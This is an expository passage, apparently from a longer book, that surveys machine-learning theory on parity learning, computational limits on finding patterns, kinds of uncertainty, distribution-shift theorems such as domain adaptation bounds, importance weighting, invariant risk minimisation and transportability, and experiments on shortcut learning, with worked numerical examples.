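Parity extends the exclusive-or to more bits, so that Y is 1 when an odd number of k particular bits are 1. The learner sees n bits and has to find out which k of them matter. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains why this is hard. If the bits are fair and independent, the parity of any wrong set of bits agrees with the label exactly half the time, even if the set is only one bit away from the right one, so a learner gets no sign that it is nearly right.

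If 10 of 100 bits matter, there are about 17 trillion possible sets of 10. Each correct label rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so 50 examples will nearly always leave only the right one, and the only difficulty is finding it.

The pattern is easy to find when the labels are clean. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman describe the standard method in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. If you add two examples bit by bit, counting 1 + 1 as 0, the label of the result is the sum of the two labels. Each example is therefore a linear equation, and a computer can solve the equations together by Gaussian elimination, the ordinary method for simultaneous equations.

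Noise ruins this method because every addition also adds up the errors. If a fraction η of the labels are wrong at random, the sum of s labels is correct with probability

1/2 + (1/2)(1 − 2η)^s

With a quarter of the labels wrong, one label is right 75% of the time, the sum of two labels is right 62.5% of the time, and the sum of ten is right about 50.05% of the time. Elimination on 100 bits may have to add up dozens of examples, which makes the result barely better than a coin toss.

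The alternative is to search all 2^n possible parities over n bits. Blum and colleagues found an algorithm that needs fewer additions because it draws far more examples, but its running time still grows as 2^(O(n/log n)), which they describe as only slightly better than exponential. For small k, researchers believe the number of steps must grow roughly as n to a power proportional to k, though nobody has proved it. A modest amount of real noise can therefore hide a pattern that a computer would find quickly in clean data.

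Neural networks can learn small parities. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on 10 to 30 bits, of which two to four mattered. For every combination of settings, they found a learning rate at which at least a fifth of the runs solved the problem within 100,000 steps. In most of these runs, the error hardly moved for a long time and then fell quickly. The networks made steady progress throughout, but it did not show in the error or the loss. Someone who stopped training during the flat stretch might have concluded that the labels were random.

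Standard training fails to learn larger parities even when the network is large enough to compute them. A network with one hidden layer can compute the parity of k bits exactly with k + 1 hidden units. But *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that when such a network starts from ordinary random weights, gradient descent with small random perturbations makes essentially no progress unless the number of steps grows exponentially with k.

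Recording intermediate steps can make parity much easier to learn. Keeping a running total of odd or even turns one problem over 100 bits into 99 problems over two bits each. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that the parity of some of the bits is hard to learn from the final answers alone, but that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can learn it efficiently if it works through intermediate results. For the parity of all the bits, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable guarantee when the model uses intermediate steps and a much weaker one when it does not.

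Parity is an extreme case because it depends on perfectly balanced bits. If B were 1 in 60% of cases, A alone would predict Y correctly 60% of the time. Real features are rarely that balanced, so in most real interactions a single column probably carries some information about the outcome.

### Patterns that take too much computing to find

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. The seed determines every bit of the output, but by definition no program that runs in practical time (formally, polynomial time) can distinguish the output from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Cryptographers rely on such generators, but nobody has proved that they exist.

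The usual measure of information, Shannon entropy, assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. By that measure, a million pseudorandom bits from a 256-bit seed contain only 256 bits of information. This is strange for anyone without the seed, who would have to guess all million bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that takes the observer's computing power into account.

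They consider every program P that can assign a probability to the data X within a time limit T, and pick the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the program's length in bits. The second is the average number of bits still needed to write down the data exactly, given the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data (short for "epistemic complexity") and the second is its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures how much structure an observer with that much computing power can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what remains as noise.

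Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom output has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. They also estimate both quantities for real data by training neural networks. Their simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. This area is small for noise, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls at once. It is large only if the network keeps learning for a long time.

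One experiment trained language models to predict the behaviour of cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. The models were given the first row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps, for three different rules. All three rules are deterministic and equally short to write down. The models mastered rule 15 quickly, improved slowly on rule 54 throughout training, and made no progress on rule 30. The output of rule 30 was noise to these models, although anyone who knew the rule could compute it quickly.

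A second experiment combined missing context with limited computing. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for only four steps on 32 cells, but hid the first h cells of the starting row from the model. With enough training the loss settled at h bits, the amount of information withheld, and more computing could not lower it further. The computing power needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, apparently because the model had to consider every possible setting of the hidden cells.

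The order of the records also matters to a limited learner. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games written in two ways, with the final position either before or after the moves. Games with the position first were harder to predict, but models trained on them extracted more structure and later did better at judging who was ahead in a position. Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on a particular new task, since the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to that task.

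Computing can also make structure easier to find. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper about AI in fundamental physics, points out that running a simulation turns structure implicit in the equations into data that a limited learner can use.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers often sort uncertainty into two types, which *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) introduces. Aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to come from chance in the thing being modeled and to be irreducible. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's ignorance, and more knowledge can reduce it. Under this scheme noise is aleatoric, and if it is truly irreducible, looking for its cause is pointless.

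The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty moves when the features change. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the randomness that remains in the outcome once the input variables are fixed, so it depends on which variables are used. A coin toss is the standard example of chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. It concludes that the distinction is clear only within a particular model.

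*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, gives the practical rule that more samples reduce epistemic uncertainty and more features per sample reduce aleatoric uncertainty. In the parcel example, no number of extra parcels would bring the error below 17% without the depot column, but adding the column brings it down to 11%.

The new column also divides the parcels into smaller groups, so some of the uncertainty that had looked like chance now comes from having too little data. With 1,000 parcels, the company can estimate the overall on-time rate with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. Only 100 of those parcels went through the second depot, so the standard error for that depot is 4 points. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates the same trade-off with a plot in which a second feature separates two overlapping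 classes but leaves more empty space between the data points.

More features reduce aleatoric uncertainty on average, but not in every case. *JUCAL* gives the example of a home that seems almost certain not to sell until the features show that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue, which brings the probability closer to one half. Similarly, the prediction for a parcel at the second depot goes from an 83% chance of being on time to an 80% chance of being late, which is slightly less certain but far more accurate.

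Some uncertainty fits neither type. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which a hidden fact fully determines the answer, leaving nothing to chance. No amount of data from the distribution where the model is in use gives any information about that fact, but a single observation of another kind reveals it. The factory is close to this case. Before work starts, ten thousand past parts put the chance of a bad day at about 5%, and another ten thousand would barely change that estimate, but inspecting one part this morning shows whether today is a bad day. Whether uncertainty can be reduced therefore depends on which observations the learner can make.

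Researchers disagree on what epistemic uncertainty is. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes a learner with only two plausible models left, one certain of yes and the other certain of no. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it means how many models are still plausible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contradictory and proposes a replacement. For missing context, it is more useful to describe what the learner has seen and what else it could observe.

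### How much of the remainder has a pattern

Noise alone is not evidence of a hidden pattern, because for any error rate, someone can imagine an unrecorded variable that explains it. Even with the depot recorded, 11% of the company's predictions are wrong. Those parcels may have had something in common that nobody wrote down, or each may have been late for its own small reason.

Some variation also has no pattern that anyone could use. At the computing budget Finzi and colleagues tested, over 99% of the information in CIFAR-5M, a large set of small pictures, was random, mostly because nobody can predict each pixel's exact value. A model can recognise a horse without predicting those values. And if the outcome depends on a pseudorandom sequence, a learner without the seed must in practice treat the sequence as random, even though it is deterministic.

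However, a weak learner's failure is poor evidence that no pattern exists. Rule 54 and the small parities would have looked mostly random to anyone who stopped training early. Finzi and colleagues expect that for natural data, more computing power will usually turn some of the apparent randomness into structure. This is a reason not to treat the errors of today's best model as a permanent limit. It also weakens some versions of the argument about missing context, because the larger model finds the extra structure in existing records.

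The four mechanisms call for different checks. Grouping the rows by day or by machine can expose a pattern across records, and a larger model or recorded intermediate steps may reveal an interaction. An unrecorded variable that changes with every case requires a new measurement. If all of these checks fail, the remaining variation may be chance or may depend on something nobody has thought to measure. Researchers face the same doubt when they have thousands of facts about a family and still cannot predict how the family will fare.

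## What theorems say about learning under shift

A theorem about distribution shift assumes some relation between the old and new distributions and derives a limit on how badly a model can do on the new one. Without such an assumption there is no limit, because every label could flip, as in the textbook example where the images labeled "cat" are now labeled "dog". So it matters how much each theorem assumes and whether anyone could check the assumption before using the model.

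### A bound with one term that nobody can measure

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result of this kind. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from one group of users and then serves a new user. They call the place that supplies the labels the source (S) and the place of use the target (T). Let H be the set of rules the training method can choose from, such as all linear rules. Then for every rule h in H,

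ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of source and target cases that h gets wrong. The middle term, ½ d(S, T), measures how far the source and target inputs differ in ways that change how often rules in H disagree. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The last term, λ, is the lowest total of source and target error that any single rule in H achieves.

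If the filter gets 2% of source messages wrong, the middle term is 30%, and λ is 1%, the filter's error for the new user is at most 33%. Suppose the best joint rule gets 0.5% of messages wrong on both source and target. The filter and the joint rule can then disagree on at most 2.5% of source messages, since one of them must be wrong wherever they disagree. Their disagreement rate can be at most 30 points higher on target messages, or 32.5%. Adding the joint rule's 0.5% error there gives the filter's maximum error of 33%. The filter may still do just as well for the new user as for the old ones.

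The middle term, the divergence, can be estimated without labels. An analyst can train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the better it succeeds, the larger the divergence. However, estimating the term from samples adds a large safety margin to the bound. For linear rules on nine features, with 10,000 unlabelled cases from each place and 95% confidence, the margin is about 57 percentage points. Reducing it to two points would take about 14 million cases from each place. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, warns more generally that such bounds can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data perfectly. People mostly use the bound to think about what can go wrong, and seldom to predict an error rate.

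Nobody can estimate λ without target labels, however many unlabelled cases they have, because λ includes a rule's error in the target, and measuring that error means comparing the rule's guesses with the labels. If a new user regards as spam the newsletters that the old users wanted, the messages look the same. When all the cats become dogs, the inputs don't change, so the middle term is zero. But any rule that is wrong on a share e of the old cases is wrong on 1 − e of the new ones, so λ is 100%. The parcel company's second depot also raised λ and not the middle term, because the recorded inputs never changed.

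Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in the cases where people would try to transfer a model, which seems reasonable for spam. If the new user labels even a few messages, training can minimise a weighted average of source and target error. Putting more weight on the target error makes the distance between the two distributions matter less, but an error estimate from a handful of messages is noisy. In their sentiment classification tests, an intermediate weight worked better than using source or target data alone or weighting every example equally.

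Many researchers have tried to shrink the middle term instead, by training models to convert inputs into a form that looks alike in source and target. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, show how this can go wrong. In their example, each case has two readings between −1 and 1, and the right answer is "yes" when the second is positive. The two readings always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. Each reading alone has the same distribution in source and target, and each alone predicts the source labels perfectly. A model that keeps only the second reading is right on every target case, while one that keeps only the first is always wrong there. Both models have zero source error and zero divergence, so they differ only in λ.

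### Two worlds with the same data

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that some common assumptions are not enough for any method to learn reliably from labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases. It examines three assumptions: that the inputs are similar in source and target, that a single rule works well in both, and that covariate shift holds, so P(Y|X) is the same in both. The first two together are enough for learning to succeed, but covariate shift combined with only one of them is not. For some pairs of distributions, every learner, however large its samples, has at least a 50% chance of getting half or more of the target cases wrong under some labelling.

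The proof constructs two worlds that produce identical data. Suppose the training patients all have odd ages in years, none of them has a certain disease, and the new patients all have even ages. Any range of ages contains nearly the same share of each group, so the inputs count as similar. No age occurs in both groups, so covariate shift also holds, whatever the new patients' labels are. In one world none of the new patients has the disease, and in the other all of them do. A learner cannot tell the worlds apart, so its error rates on the new patients in the two worlds add up to 100%, and in one of them it must be wrong at least half the time.

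A doctor would assume that people of 60 and 61 have similar risks, since nobody would seriously expect disease to depend on whether an age is odd. The covariate shift assumption, that P(Y|X) stays the same at each value of X, does not by itself imply this similarity. In records with dozens of measurements, hardly any new patient exactly matches an old one, so an unchanged P(Y|X) is of little use without some idea of which patients are alike.

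Learning under shift can require a lot of data even under strong assumptions. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings where most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the target distribution, and no more labels are needed than in ordinary learning. Unlabelled target data can therefore help a good deal if the right assumption links the source and the target.

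### Reweighting the cases at hand

When covariate shift does hold and the training data cover the new cases, the standard remedy is importance weighting. Each training case gets the weight

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

which is how common such inputs are in the target relative to the source. The weighted average error on the training distribution then equals the expected error in the target.

Suppose a clinic's training data are 90% younger patients and 10% older ones, and a new clinic has equal numbers of each. A model gets 5% of the younger patients wrong and 25% of the older ones. Its error on the training data is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%, but at the new clinic it will be 15%. To estimate the new error from the old data, each patient is weighted by their group's share at the new clinic divided by its share in the training data. The weights are 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for a younger patient and 0.5/0.1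 = 5 for an older one. The weighted error is then 0.9 × 0.56 × 5% + 0.1 × 5 × 25% ≈ 15%, calculated without any labels from the new clinic. Training with these weights also makes errors on older patients count more.

Weighting makes estimates less precise. Out of 1,000 training patients, the 100 older ones now carry half the weight, and for a typical average the 1,000 weighted patients give only about as much precision as 360 patients from the new clinic. If just one patient in 1,000 were older, that patient would have a weight of 500 and could determine half the result. If none were, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero, and no adjustment to the younger patients' data would provide information about older ones. Johansson and colleagues point out that such gaps are typical of modern problems, because the more features each case has, the less likely the data from the two places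 are to overlap.

An analyst can use unlabelled data to look for gaps, but it is harder to check whether P(Y|X) has stayed the same, and wrongly assuming that it has can make reweighting worse than doing nothing. In an example from Ben-David and colleagues' impossibility paper, the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The label is "no" between 0.7 and 0.9 and "yes" everywhere else. The learner can choose only a single cut-off, with "yes" below it and "no" above. The best cut-off for the source is 0.7, which gets only the top tenth wrong. All the target cases are in that top tenth, and the learner has the same data whether their labels are still "yes" or have changed to "no". If they are still "yes", the unweighted rule gets every target case wrong, and reweighting fixes this by moving the cut-off to 1. If they have changed to "no", the unweighted rule gets every target case right,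 and reweighting gets every one wrong.

### Relations that hold in several environments

Importance weighting assumes that P(Y|X) is stable. Another approach uses data from several places to find which relations are stable. Suppose rainfall affects harvests, and harvests affect the local price of grain. A given amount of rain produces the same average harvest everywhere, but a poor harvest raises prices sharply in an isolated region and hardly at all near a port. A model that infers the harvest from the price can do very well in isolated regions and fail near a port, while a model that uses rainfall works in both.

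*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this idea into a statistical method called invariant causal prediction. The analyst groups the data by environment and tests, for every subset of the features, whether the relation between those features and the outcome could be the same in all the environments. The method reports only the features that belong to every subset that passed. With a high probability that the analyst sets in advance, all of the reported features are direct causes of the outcome.

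The harvest example has four subsets. The empty one fails if regions differ in rainfall, because their harvests then differ too. Price fails, both alone and with rain, because the information it adds about the harvest varies between regions. Only rain passes, so the method returns rain. If every region had the same weather, the empty subset would also pass, and the method would return nothing. This caution is one of the method's strengths, because data from identical environments can't show whether a relation is stable or fragile, which was the naturalist's difficulty with the foxes.

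The guarantee holds only if no environment changes the outcome's own mechanism, and the main results also assume that no hidden variable influences both the outcome and its recorded causes. If the port region used a new fertiliser that nobody recorded, the same rain would bring a larger harvest there, and even the relation between rain and harvest would fail the test. The test can detect missing context of this kind as long as it varies among the regions in the data. If the fertiliser arrived only after the records ended, every test would pass, but the predictions would still be wrong.

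This method needs meaningful features, such as rainfall, but an image supplies only pixels. In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which tries to learn suitable features along with the predictor. The model has a part Φ that turns raw inputs into features and a classifier w that turns those features into an answer. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) says that Φ elicits an invariant predictor if the same w achieves the lowest error possible with Φ's features in every environment. IRM looks for the Φ and w with the lowest average training error that satisfy this condition. The exact problem is very hard to solve, so in practice training adds a penalty whenever a small change to w would reduce the error in some environment.

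*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) summarises the main guarantee that Arjovsky and colleagues proved for invariant risk minimization. With linear features and linear classifiers, a predictor that is invariant across the training environments stays invariant in all others, provided the training environments are diverse enough.

The weak point of invariant risk minimization (IRM) is how diverse the training environments must be. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied data with two kinds of hidden feature. Invariant features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while environmental features have a relation that varies. They assumed infinite data from each environment to rule out errors from small samples. In the linear case, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more training environments than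 environmental features. With fewer, its solution relies on environmental features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training error than the best invariant one. Data from 200 hospitals would be enough if 150 features varied this way, but not if 250 did. For complex data such as images, they expect far more environmental features than environments.

For nonlinear models the result is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some predictor always nearly minimises the IRM objective and behaves almost exactly like the best invariant predictor on the training environments, but makes the same predictions as an ordinarily trained model on nearly every case in a sufficiently different test environment. If the relation between the environmental features and the label has reversed in that environment, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero. They extend their results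 to several alternatives to IRM.

The theorem shows that the objective permits a bad solution, but not that training will find it. Neural networks often don't learn bad solutions that their training objective permits. Whether they do here has to be settled by experiment, and researchers have tried to do this by comparing invariance methods on benchmarks. But a guarantee requires training environments that roughly cover the ones the model will encounter, and with those, ordinary training would already do fairly well.

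### Knowing which mechanisms differ

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim began developing their theory of transportability around 2011. It assumes that somebody already knows what is stable, instead of trying to discover it, and works out what follows. The analyst draws a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and marks every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations.

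Suppose a trial in Los Angeles finds that a treatment cures 80% of younger patients and 40% of older ones. If 70% of the patients there are younger, the overall cure rate is 68%. A doctor in New York, where 40% are younger, wants to know what to expect. If the cities differ only in their patients' ages, the diagram has a mark on age alone, and the theory gives

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

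where the star refers to New York, z is the age group, and do(x) means that somebody gives the treatment instead of merely observing who gets it. The answer is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 40% = 56%. The arithmetic is the same as in importance weighting, but the diagram justifies it.

Now suppose the trial recorded grey hair instead of age, and fewer patients in New York have grey hair. If that is because they are younger, more of them will recover than in Los Angeles. If it is because more of them dye their hair, the Los Angeles cure rate still applies, and adjusting it for hair colour would make it wrong. The figures on hair and recovery could be identical in both cases, so the doctor needs other information to know which explanation is true and therefore which calculation is right.

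If the diagram is correct, Bareinboim and Pearl's procedure finds a formula for transferring the result whenever one exists. When none exists, better statistics won't help. Johansson and colleagues adapt one of Bareinboim and Pearl's lemmas to prediction: if two hypotheses fit all the available data and assumptions but make different predictions for the target, those data can't show which is right. The odd and even ages are an example.

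The variables an analyst leaves unmarked are the most consequential part of a diagram, because leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that its mechanism is the same in both places. For Lysford's river, an analyst would have had to mark the water commission's chemical readings as untrustworthy, and few people would have had a reason to. Transportability makes the necessary knowledge explicit so that others can dispute it, but it cannot supply that knowledge.

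### No free lunch in a structured world

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved a much broader impossibility result, the no-free-lunch theorems for supervised learning, which seem to threaten learning in general. According to the theorems, every learner does equally well on average over all possible ways of labelling the cases it has not seen. For example, three unseen cases with yes-or-no labels can be labelled in eight ways. Averaged over those eight, any set of guesses gets 1.5 right, whether it comes from a neural network or coin flips.

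The average gives every combination the same weight. In *No free delivery service*, Nickel (2024) notes the common criticism that this amounts to assuming a universe hostile to induction. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues developed the criticism in detail in 2023. They measure a dataset's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Almost all possible labellings are complex. Of all the ways to label 1,000 cases yes or no, fewer than one in 10³⁰ can come from a program at least 100 bits shorter than a plain list of the labels. Real datasets are nearly always among the rare compressible ones. Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns, that networks designed for images can compress data from unrelated fields, and that even untrained language models with random weights tend to produce simple sequences.

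This is a good reply to the argument that the no free lunch theorems show general-purpose learning can't work. It helps much less against distribution shift, because a simple pattern need not be stable. "The farmer always feeds us" is simpler than "the farmer feeds us until late November", so a preference for simplicity leads the turkey to the wrong prediction. In *Projection and Projectability*, an essay on dataset shift, the philosopher Corfield gives the example of someone who sees only green leaves from May to July. The simplest generalisation is that leaves are green, but people don't extend it to November, because they know about autumn. They may extend "emeralds are green" to any month, because they know something about minerals. Corfield concludes that confidence in extending a pattern has to rest on background knowledge. A model might get some of that knowledge from varied data.

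Nickel proves a stronger result for passively collected data from social systems. A film service, for example, has ratings only for films that its users chose or that it recommended to them, and a few popular films get most of the ratings. Nickel considers every complete table of ratings that fits both the observed ones and some assumption, such as that a few underlying tastes explain everyone's preferences. He proves that these tables differ so much across most of their entries that no estimate from the observed ratings, even a reweighted one, can be reliably close to a model's true error in predicting every user's opinion of every film. He also argues that collecting more data in the same way is a hopelessly inefficient remedy.

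Of these theorems, Nickel's comes closest to the moderate version of the argument about missing context, because it concerns failures that a held-out test cannot reveal. But his target is demanding, because it counts every pair of user and film equally, while a film service mainly needs to be right about films that a user might watch. Nickel applies the same analysis to question answering, where the data consist of whatever people have published. Weighting all facts equally there seems more reasonable for some purposes, such as judging whether a model can reason about obscure subjects, than for judging its everyday usefulness.

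### What a robust agent must have learned

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that copes with distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment.

The proof infers what an agent knows from its choices under different shifts. Suppose an agent bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, and a correct bet pays the same either way. It bets on dry weather, which shows only that it puts the chance of rain below one half. Now suppose that, with probability q, something forces it to rain, and otherwise the weather is unaffected. If the agent switches to betting on rain when q passes 0.286, the chance of rain at that point must be one half. Solving q + (1 − q)p = 0.5 gives an original chance of p = 0.3. An observer who applies many such shifts to different variables and records where the best decision changes can reconstruct both the arrows of the causal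 diagram and the probabilities.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent must choose optimally under a very large set of shifts, namely all mixtures of interventions on single variables. If it is only nearly optimal, the observer recovers an approximate model.
- The agent must have a suitable policy for each shift, so it needs some information about which shift has happened.
- The agent's decision must not affect the other variables that determine its payoff, as a bet doesn't affect the weather.
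- The best decision must depend on the distribution. An agent that should do the same thing whatever happens need not know anything.

The result holds for almost all environments that meet these conditions but covers only the variables that influence the payoff. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that a good enough causal model is sufficient for choosing well under the shifts.

The theorem gives some support to critics who say that correlations in a fixed dataset aren't enough, since many causal models can fit the same observations. It doesn't support the strong version of their argument, because it doesn't restrict how an agent gets its causal model. An agent might learn one by experimenting, or from text in which people describe causes. A system that copes with a few common shifts also doesn't need a full causal model. Finally, the theorem assumes a fixed set of variables, so it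 describes robustness in a small world, where the fish model would already have a variable for Dale's debts.

### Populations instead of distributions

All these results assume that each hospital or user has a distribution. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, argue that no true data-generating distribution exists. Corfield raises a similar doubt, recalling that he heard the statistician Peter Grünwald ask whether Tolstoy's writings came from a probability distribution. Although anyone can model *War and Peace* with probabilities, it is unclear what it would mean for one such model to be true.

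Höltgen and Williamson's main example is a bank that predicts whether borrowers will default. Suppose that only three people out of millions share a favourable profile, including a very high income, and two of them happened to default. If the true probability of default is the frequency in the population, it is two thirds for this profile. But one more such borrower, or counting defaults over 20 years instead of 10, could change that figure greatly, and no sensible bank would refuse a loan because of it. The bank wants a general pattern that predicts well on average. Höltgen and Williamson think that talk of a true P(Y|X) obscures this aim and the choices of population and features that the probability depends on.

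One proposal starts from a finite population of actual cases, some of which are in the training set, and adapts a classical theorem to show that learning still makes sense. The theorem needs no probabilities. It considers every way to draw half the population as a training set and counts the draws that would mislead. For 400,000 cases and linear rules on nine features, fewer than one draw in 7,000 gives any rule a training error more than five percentage points away from its error on the other half.

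The finite population also makes it possible to describe how cases got into the data. Höltgen and Williamson use a formula from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng. For a population of N cases with l of them in the sample, the gap between a model's average error in the sample and in the population has the size

|ρ| × √((N − l)/l) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors across the population and ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and having a high error. Take a million patients, of whom 10,000 are in the data, and a model that is wrong about 10% of them all, so σ is 0.3. If ρ is −0.01, meaning that hospitals are very slightly less likely to record the patients the model gets wrong, the gap is 0.01 × 9.95 × 0.3, or about three percentage points. The recorded patients would suggest an error of 7%. With a random sample of 10,000, the typical gap would be a tenth as large.

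This seems a better way to think about a hospital or a bank, because it leads us to ask who is in the data and how they got there. But it doesn't reduce the need for assumptions. The theorem shows that most ways of dividing the population are harmless, but a bank always trains on the past and predicts the future, which is an atypical division. And ρ depends on errors for people nobody recorded, so it is as hard to measure as λ. Elsewhere in the subject, the usual vocabulary of distributions does little harm, as long as P is treated as a way of modelling some population and not as a fact about the world.

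### Whether the assumptions hold

A proof can show what follows from an assumption, but not whether the assumption will hold at a particular hospital next year. The methods differ in how much an analyst can check their assumptions using unlabelled cases from the new setting.

| Result | What has to be true | What unlabelled target cases can check |
|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation bound | Similar inputs, and one rule that works in both places | The inputs |
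| Importance weighting | The same P(Y\|X), and training cases wherever there are target cases | The overlap |
| Invariant causal prediction | Nothing changes the outcome's own mechanism, and no hidden variable interferes | Neither condition |
| IRM, linear case | More training environments than environmental features | Nothing, since nobody knows how many such features there are |
| Transportability | A correct diagram of which mechanisms differ | Some differences in the inputs, but not their causes |

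A modest number of labels from the target can be more useful than any of these. If staff at a new hospital establish the true outcome for 400 randomly chosen patients and the model is wrong about 40, its error rate there is about 10%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. This estimate requires no assumptions about how the new hospital relates to the old one, and it is far tighter than a bound of 33%. But it applies only to the hospital's patients at the time of the check, and the outcomes can take months to arrive.

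The theorems also don't establish how often relations in real data change, or by how much. They show that an unrecorded change could in principle make a model wrong about every case, yet the American sepsis model kept about 70% of its advantage over chance when tested on Swiss patients. One way to learn more is to build datasets in which the experimenter controls exactly what changes.

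## Experiments that change the data on purpose

Changing one thing in a dataset while keeping the rest fixed gives good evidence about what makes a model fail. But the experimenter chooses how large the change is, so the results can't show how often such changes happen outside the experiment.

### Shortcuts that pass the held-out test

In a well-known 2019 experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues used coloured digits to test invariant risk minimisation. Models had to classify handwritten digits as 0–4 or 5–9. The researchers gave a quarter of the images the wrong label, so a model that read every digit correctly would match the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label 90% of the time in one training set and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test set.

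In training, colour is a better guide to the label than the digit, because following it is right 85% of the time on average. A model that follows colour will beat a perfect reader of digits on held-out images from the training sets, but will be right only 10% of the time on the test set. An ordinarily trained network scored about 17% on the test set, and one trained with invariant risk minimisation scored about 67%. Removing the colour by training a network on grey versions of the same images raised the score to about 73%, which confirms that the colour caused the failure.

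Shortcuts like the one Arjovsky and colleagues planted also occur unplanned in ordinary photo collections. *Nonsense can make sense to machine learning models*, a news article from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), describes work that Brandon Carter and colleagues presented in 2021. They covered more and more of each image to find the smallest piece that a model would still classify confidently. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, gave confident answers with 95% of the image missing. For traffic lights and street signs, the remaining pieces were often image edges or patterns of sky. The researchers called this overinterpretation.

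A nearly blank picture is unlike anything in the training data, so a confident answer to one doesn't prove that the model ignores the traffic light when the light is visible. The more worrying finding is that the scraps are valid signals within the dataset, so a held-out test can't expose the problem, just as it couldn't with the students in the blood test. Carter blamed the datasets more than the models, and MIT CSAIL mentions photographing objects against uninformative backgrounds as a possible remedy. This would work much like making the digits grey.

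Sometimes the data don't determine which pattern a model will learn. D'Amour and colleagues, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022), trained the same kind of model many times, changing only incidental details such as the random numbers it started from. The copies had nearly identical scores on held-out data but differed much more on stress tests, such as classifying pixelated photographs. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that are equally good on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

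They also illustrate the problem with a simple model of an epidemic. In one version, each infected person infects 0.6 others a day and stays infectious for 2.5 days on average. In the other, each infects 0.25 others a day and stays infectious for 20 days. Early on, infections grow by about 22% a day in both versions, so you can't tell them apart from the first weeks of case counts. But at the peak, about 6% of the population is infected at once in the first version and 48% in the second. Choosing between them requires other information, such as how long patients remain infectious. For photographs, a developer can choose among the copies by running a stress test, but only if somebody has thought of the right test.

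### A model that predicts orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues applied this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for systems it had not seen had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from guessing that each planet stays where it is.

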